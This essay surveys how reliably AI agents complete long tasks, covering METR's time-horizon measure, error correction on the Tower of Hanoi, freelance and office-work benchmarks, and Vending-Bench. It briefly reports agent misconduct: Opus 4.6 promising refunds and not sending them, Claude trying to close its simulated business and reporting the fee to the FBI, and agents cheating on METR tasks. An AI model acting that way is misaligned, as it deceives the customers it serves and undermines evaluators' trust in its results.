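The same arithmetic can produce a drop that resembles Apple's collapse. A model that makes each Hanoi move with 99% accuracy, however many disks there are, would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8 and 0.003% with 10. But constant accuracy does not explain all of Apple's results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12.

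The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout a task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the main experiment had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

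When the researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. GPT-4 had similarly defended a wrong digit once it was in the context. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but they were just as vulnerable to earlier mistakes. Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response.

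### What error correction changes

A system can also catch errors before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to a model for each move and includes only the information needed for that move. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

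1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If each vote is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of two votes to win, the wrong answer wins only about once in 10,000 steps. This raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 99%. A lead of four votes reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million, enough to complete the 20-disk puzzle about 99% of the time. MAKER made every move correctly using fairly small models that were not trained to reason.

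The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model misreads a position in the same way every time, voting will confirm the mistake. MAKER reduces this risk by discarding answers with warning signs such as the wrong format, which often accompany faulty reasoning. The researchers also divided the task into steps themselves, and how to automate this for new tasks is still an open question. Their result shows that small errors don't have to make very long tasks impossible, but it does not show that the models could have planned such a task.

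*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) proves that dividing a task and cross-checking the parts can keep the error rate close to zero even when the chain of steps is long. The proof does not cover agents that debate one another, because their arguments can be persuasive but wrong.

A model can avoid many of these errors by writing a program and running it. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to work out the next term of a hidden logical formula from examples and all the earlier terms. With 127 earlier terms and no tools, the frontier models Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 each got 3 of 100 answers right. When they could run code, they got 49 and 50 out of 50. The earlier terms they received were all correct, so the errors came from the calculation within a single step, which had become too long for them to do reliably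 in text.

The researchers also let two smaller models solve one step with code and then stopped them from running more code. The models could still see the successful program and revise their next answer three times, but they did no better than chance. They needed the program's output, much as GPT-4 had needed VAL's feedback in Blocksworld. In open-ended software projects, running the code provides only part of this help, because it can expose a bug but may not show that the programmer built the wrong thing.

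## METR's measure of how long a task an AI can finish

Tasks such as fixing a bug or training a small language model can't be measured in moves, as a Tower of Hanoi solution can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of such tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

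The researchers wanted a unit that means something outside the test, which a percentage score on a benchmark usually doesn't. They also found that the time human experts took to complete a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. In its announcement of the paper, METR suggested that this was because agents often had more trouble with stringing many actions together than with the skills each step required.

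### From human times to a curve

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. The original suite had 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number to 228 in January 2026.

For most tasks, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

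Each model then attempts every task six times in a harness. METR searches the runs for signs of cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score of any suspicious run. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes people, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer, and exp is the exponential function. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, so *P* is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the model's successes and failures.

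GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) on the original suite. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success, was 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two figures determine the curve's slope, *β*. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so *β* × log₂(137/25) equals the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Since log₂(137/25) is 2.45, *β* is about 0.57. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

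The same curve puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the 99% figure may matter more than the 50% one for work in which a mistake has serious consequences.

GPT-5's curve is also flatter than a constant error rate would produce. If the model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake for each minute a task takes a person, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above the 25 that METR measured. This is probably because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects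 a mix of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, so retrying a failed task often won't help.

### Why a two-hour horizon is not two hours of independent work

The chart of time horizons became one of the best-known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people share it, often suggesting that AI will soon replace a large fraction of office workers. Many readers also misread the vertical axis as showing how long an AI can run on its own.

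METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the AI runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up. A model could therefore finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes. Running for a whole day without accomplishing anything would not lengthen its horizon.

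A model can't lengthen its time horizon by doing many small jobs. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Completing such tasks is close to long-term agency, although they involve much less contact with other people than most long projects do.

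METR's human times come from professionals who are new to each project, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Someone who had worked on the same code for years might finish in far less time, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore might not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From two seconds to a working week

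The table tracks the longest horizons and includes a few other models for comparison. The figure for GPT-2 comes from *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), and the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes from METR's separate evaluation of that model.

| Model | Released | Original suite | Later suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
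| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | about a working week |

The figures in the last column come from different analyses. Those for GPT-4 through Opus 4.5 date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting that discourages extreme values, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes that correction. The figure for Astra comes from the longer suite of November 2026.

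These central estimates also have wide margins of error. METR's 95% interval ran from just under three hours to about 12 hours for Opus 4.5, and from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and its suite had few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6 to fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

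### Doubling times of seven, four and under four months

If a horizon grows from *h*₁ to *h*₂ over a period *T*, its doubling time *D* is

*D* = *T* / log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁)

GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes and Opus 4.6's was about 720 minutes (12 hours), an increase of about 206 times, or 7.7 doublings. Just under 35 months separated the two releases, so the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. Opus 4.6's horizon has a wide margin of error, but this has a limited effect on the doubling time, which would be 5.3 months with a horizon of 5.3 hours and 3.4 months with one of 66 hours. A twelvefold difference in the final horizon changes the doubling time by a factor of only about 1.6 because the calculation uses the horizon's logarithm.

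The same calculation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 gives a slower pace, with the horizon growing about a hundredfold in 49 months, or doubling every 7.3 months. The estimated doubling time therefore depends heavily on the period chosen. METR's original estimate of seven months came from a line fitted to all the leading models from 2019 to early 2025, and most of that period was in the slower era. On the January 2026 suite, a line fitted to models since 2023 gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, and starting in 2024 gives 89 days.

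The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's original suite and 131 days on the new one. When METR changed the suite, its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon fell by 35% and its estimate of GPT-5's rose by 55%. Based on these two models alone, the doubling time would be 6.2 months on the original suite and 4.9 months on the new one. METR attributes the difference to the new suite's slightly different mix of task difficulty.

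By November 2026 the reported doubling time was 3.6 months, measured on another task suite. That is longer than the 89 days (2.9 months) METR had already found for models since 2024, so it is safer to conclude that growth had stayed fast than that it had accelerated further. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at seven months.

Progress seems to have sped up in reality, not only on the chart. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's original tasks at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 historically. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but the speed-up was moderate and GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

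Reinforcement learning is still the leading explanation for the faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models on them. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending and developers could no longer increase it so quickly. The figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

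### Whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as large as the step from 30 minutes to five hours, because both multiply the horizon by ten. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested whether the two steps are equally hard for a model. He reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs with a method that lets difficulty rise faster at some task lengths than at others.

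Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. A slight improvement in a model can therefore quickly raise the length of task it can finish from 2 minutes to 30, which makes the improvement look much larger than it is.

GPT-4 was near the bottom of this stretch, so the scale may explain some of the rapid growth after 2023, but it cannot explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than a year later, so the horizon doubled every three months or slightly more in the range where Fithian found METR's assumption reasonable.

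The human times are another source of error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that it expected to take eight hours or more, and the rest relied on estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating each human time as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

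The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects every task's time by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same.

Leaving out people's failed attempts makes METR's horizons too low, whereas METR worries that unfamiliar work makes them too high. A person who gives up after ten hours shows that the task is long, but METR's average excludes that attempt. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. He could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their quick times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low, which would change the growth rate.

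### Clean tasks and messy work

A test suite that a program can score has to consist of clean tasks, with complete instructions, a fixed goal and no colleagues to persuade. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that they also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

AI-written code can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable to the programmers who maintain a project. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, uses such tests to check code. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows*, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

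This limits what we can predict about employment from the horizon. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports far shorter task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google. Even on METR's own tasks, a model's score depends heavily on how the evaluators detect and treat cheating, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

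The harness also matters, though less than on ARC-AGI-3. When METR moved the original tasks to a different testing system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from about two hours to two and three-quarters. Neither change is larger than the margin of error.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecast

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, published predictions for 2026. The leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours to allow for the faster recent pace, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

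Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra looked at the individual tasks rather than taking that number literally, because its margin of error was enormous. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, and four reliably. By 5 March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess for December to more than 100 hours.

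She gave too much weight to the long-run trend when the recent one was faster. Her new guess is close to what the trend reported in November implies. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours in early February would become about 96 by the end of December. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is close to the top of her January range and well below 100 hours. But Astra came out in September, METR measured it on a different suite of tasks from the one she had in mind, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

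Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning at such lengths. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on everything that came before. But in a month-long software project, one team can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system, and a written plan may even help. She suspects that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

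If every long project could be broken up this way, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide up the goal, others would carry out the pieces, and written records would replace one worker's memory of the whole. Cotra expects this to work for a surprisingly large class of software but probably not for everything. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi avoided this difficulty only because its designers had divided the work into single moves.

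One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need. A project that 50 people could finish in a week would count as a week-long task, even if it took a year of labour in total. This measure would better reflect how hard a task is to divide, but timing whole teams would cost far more than timing individuals, and METR has struggled to time individuals on tasks longer than eight hours.

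### The update of November 2026

Outsiders had complained for months that the tasks in METR's suite were too short. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* asked for more tasks between 16 hours and five days long, the range that new models were entering. METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report on abilities that matter for automating AI research. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

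The new suite includes tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks in this suite that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

This settles the main doubt about the earlier values above 16 hours, that they relied on extending a curve beyond the tasks that supported it. But it makes the other problem worse, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The growth rate would be unaffected if the estimates were wrong by the same factor at every length, but if they were more inflated for week-long tasks than for day-long ones, recent progress would look faster than it was. ErnestScribbler's check offers some reassurance about random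 errors in the times but little about a bias that grows with task length.

Still, GPT-4 could do tasks that take people a few minutes, and models now do some that take people days. Even if the latest figure were five times too high, the corrected horizon of eight hours would be more than 100 times GPT-4's. Errors in the human times could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

### Designing a test and judging an argument

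METR also added open-ended tasks that no program can score, because a system that automates AI research must be able to choose what to study as well as write code. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such choices. It may take years to find out whether a new research direction was a good one, so a developer has no quick result on which to base the model's reward.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, finding a task that depends on it, and foreseeing how a model might score well without the ability being tested. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

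The models had nevertheless improved. METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached "borderline above the bar". These ratings are consistent with none of the designs being useful only if the bar is lower than the one METR would use in its own research. Similarly, Hong and colleagues found at Epoch that models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

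In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar test, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, before Opus 5.5's release in September. It is a set of conceptual arguments with ratings (METR, 2026). The task needs no tools, long plan or lasting memory, so a model that does poorly has probably misjudged the argument itself. A better harness or longer context window would not obviously help.

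These tasks do not have a time horizon, and giving them one would be difficult because the method needs a clear line between success and failure and a typical human time. A person may spend an hour designing an evaluation that turns out good or bad, and experts may disagree about which it is. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. There are also only a few of them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results, but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

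### Choosing between safety proposals

TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measures a narrower kind of judgment than METR's design task. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and chooses the better one, and the researchers compare its choices with experts' labels. The model doesn't have to invent anything or carry out the research. Choosing well between proposals is part of how a senior researcher decides what a team should work on for the next few months.

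On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that people would reach 77%. The human figure shows that the labels are partly a matter of opinion, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. But the model closed only a little more than a third of the gap between guessing and the estimated human score.

In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points in either direction, so these scores don't show that models' judgment had become worse, and even the original 60% was barely distinguishable from guessing. The rerun also doesn't support the idea that this kind of judgment improves automatically as models get better at coding. In the same period, the horizon on METR's checkable tasks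 kept growing, and GPT-6.2 got a perfect score on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

Two explanations fit these results. Models may lack the judgment because training so rarely rewards it, in which case developers would need a new source of feedback, such as many more expert ratings. Or they may have some of it but fail to use it in this format, just as language models often failed to take a character's beliefs into account until the prompt mentioned them. A test that gave models and people the same explicit criteria for a good proposal would help to distinguish the two. On METR's design task, models went from well below the bar to around it in a year, which suggests that at least some kinds of judgment can improve, even though researchers cannot yet estimate a doubling time for them.

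## Paid projects, office work and simulated businesses

Most of METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the result, but much of the work people would like to hand over to AI has neither. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, programmers tried to hand over such work anyway by giving the model a goal in plain language and letting it run unattended.

### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

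The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, the best known of these early agents, on 30 March 2023. The user typed in a role and a few goals. One suggested role was an entrepreneur that would build and run businesses to increase the user's net worth. At each step, the program prompted GPT-4 for a plan, a criticism of that plan and one command, such as a web search. It then ran the command and sent GPT-4 the result with the next prompt.

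AutoGPT often got stuck repeating searches or revising its plan without carrying it out. A few web pages were enough to fill GPT-4's context window, so AutoGPT kept older steps in an external memory and retrieved those that looked relevant. If it did not retrieve the record of a failed search, GPT-4 received almost the same text as before and was likely to generate the same search. Having the record in the context window did not always help, because a text full of repetitions makes another repetition more likely.

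Every prompt included the user's goals but not a full record of what the agent had finished, so a run could drift into a side task or redo old work. Long runs were also expensive. At GPT-4's launch price of 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, a step that filled the context window cost about 24 cents, so 100 such steps cost about $24. The failures are unsurprising given METR's later estimate that GPT-4 could handle tasks of about five minutes, since building a business takes far longer.

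### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on work that professionals had already done, most of it for clients. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

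The researchers first tried grading with a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Human evaluators now compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's.

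Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would also agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. Agreement is a more demanding test of the grading now that agents pass far more projects.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 230 private projects used for scoring. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for its new model at high effort, or about 95 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached about 21%. The rate counts every project equally, so if Fable 5.2 succeeded mostly on small projects, it may have completed much less than 41% of the work measured in hours or dollars.

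Astra completed fewer projects than its time horizon of about a working week would suggest. Half of the projects took less than 11.5 hours, so Astra should have completed well over half of them if they resembled METR's tasks. The type of work is one likely reason for the difference. A project may call for a 3D model or an edited video, and an agent that cannot judge how its video looks will fail even if it plans well.

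The failures in the first round partly fit this explanation. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' summary of their Epoch trial, 45.6% of the failures were below professional standard, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. An agent could have caught many of the incomplete or malformed files by opening its work before submitting it, so they show a failure to notice and repair mistakes. That is better evidence of weak long-term agency than an ugly design is.

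The index also omits some of what makes long projects difficult. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with other people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent therefore never has to ask a client what an ambiguous sentence means or change its plan three weeks into the job.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Employees rely on unwritten habits and standards, whereas a freelancer's brief is written for an outsider. Epoch's trial of AI on its own staff's work comes closer to testing whether models can handle those unwritten standards. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do.

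A score of 100% on one of Epoch's checklists meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had seen many examples of Epoch's style when it produced its overcrowded chart, but it had not inferred the unwritten rule to keep charts simple.

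Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of general capabilities when Hong tested them and four other models in November, but neither met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects that same month. The two results are compatible because the tests applied different standards. A client may accept a $200 logo that is as good as the freelancer's, while a research organisation must be able to trust every number in an article.

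A model can also score high on average but complete few tasks, because small chances of error accumulate over requirements as they do over steps. If errors are independent, a model that meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time meets all 20 only 36% of the time. Someone then has to check all 20 to find any that it missed. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the economic effects of AI have lagged behind its test scores. They expect usefulness to jump as models reach the full standard on one task after another.

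### Running a vending machine for a year

In the freelance and office tests, the agent's job ends when it submits its work. A shopkeeper's decisions have longer-lasting effects, because an order placed today changes next month's stock and available cash. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can handle such lasting effects by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. Each step is easy, so a failure over several months should reveal a lack of what the paper calls long-term coherence rather than of skill.

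The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the takings. In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the simulation. But its worst run ended with less than the starting $500, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

These runs often began with a small mistake about a delivery. In one, Claude assumed its stock had arrived because the expected date had come, tried to fill the machine and failed. It concluded the business had collapsed and tried to close it, which the simulation did not allow. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, Claude reported it to the FBI as a crime. Waiting a day and checking the inventory would have solved the original problem. Each false conclusion went into the record Claude used for its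 next decision.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent's context window filled up and when its run went wrong, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented these collapses. The agents needed to treat a surprising result as a reason to doubt an earlier assumption.

Later models have done much better. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and again starts each agent with $500. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished the year with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Averages this high would be unlikely if the businesses regularly collapsed halfway through the year. In a version called the Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine.

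But the balance depends on more than coherence. An agent that bargains harder with suppliers earns more even if it is no better at keeping track of its orders. Andon Labs, which runs the test, found that Opus 4.6 had also saved money by promising customers refunds and not sending them. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, argues that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It instead links performance to particular sites and to how well the agent carries out the work there.

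### Naam's comparison with company data

Simulations and sample projects are still tests, but AI companies can also observe what happens when their staff give agents real work. The writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that data from OpenAI and Google show agents to be far less capable than the time-horizon charts suggest.

Naam compares the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time on benchmarks and in work inside OpenAI and Google. His benchmark figure is 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. It comes from estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a METR time horizon. He calculates that 26.7 hours is 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which he takes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at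 Google.

A company's staff may not have been using the best model in the world, so Naam also compares each company's data with benchmark estimates for matching models. The ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. For *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, they are 111 and 114. Naam says part of the gap arises because benchmarks rely on clean tasks that a program can score.

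OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) explains how the company obtains such data. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken and leaves out sessions whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI published new results in November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough estimates from fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those rates.

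| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they extend the curve far below two hours. But the 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, so his result does not seem to depend on an unusual method. The estimates also fit his claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. The 50% horizon, however, doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months on METR's latest suite. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become able to do many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

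### Why the company figures might be too low

Some of the tasks that staff delegate may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. Such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to succeed 80% of the time overall. On METR's original suite, GPT-5 could do that only on tasks of about five minutes, whereas its ordinary 80% horizon is 25 minutes. If 19% of tasks were impossible, its horizon would fall below one minute, and above 20% it would not have one.

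So a modest share of impossible tasks could produce a gap as large as Naam's at the 80% level, but not at the 50% level. There, if 19% of tasks were impossible, GPT-5's horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 77. METR's figure for Astra, about a working week, is roughly 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's October data, and impossible tasks can explain only a small part of that difference.

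The definition of success probably explains more. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. In OpenAI's earlier data, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so no longer counting those tasks as successes would cut the success rate by more than half. Some interventions correct an agent's mistake, but others may only supply a detail that the researcher forgot to mention and that METR's instructions would have included.

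The two sets of human times may also differ because METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's classifier may estimate how long a researcher who knows the code would take. The same achievement would then look shorter on OpenAI's scale. The published figures don't show how large this effect is, because the classifier's estimates are not timings of real people.

The results also depend on which tasks staff delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. If checks rose from a quarter to half of a workload made up of these two types, the average success rate would rise from 39% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September post lists monitoring runs among the uses that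 grew most noticeably in 2026. But it also reports that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push success rates down, so the combined effect could raise or lower the average.

Naam also objects that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. He criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that Claude produced some of the ratings itself. This share of supervised work cannot be converted into a time horizon.

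Naam's data are strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of how long agents can work alone in a company. They are weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since METR expects horizons to differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The ratio also depends heavily on his choice of 80%, which is reasonable for work that nobody checks but less relevant to work where someone is available to correct mistakes.

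OpenAI's researchers mostly do the second kind of work. In September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Researchers evidently find agents worth using even when they fail often, perhaps because checking and correcting an attempt takes less time than doing the job. The researchers still complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

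## Memory and learning after training

Agents mostly don't improve in response to repeated complaints like those OpenAI's researchers made about theirs, because their weights stay fixed while they work and a correction helps only while it is in the context. An employee who kept hearing the same complaints would usually improve within a few months.

In 2023, Bubeck thought memory and learning were the most important of GPT-4's gaps, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave the model a score of zero for storing long-term memories. Developers can try to fill these gaps by making the context longer, storing facts for the model to look up, letting the model write notes, or changing its weights after training.

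### Longer context

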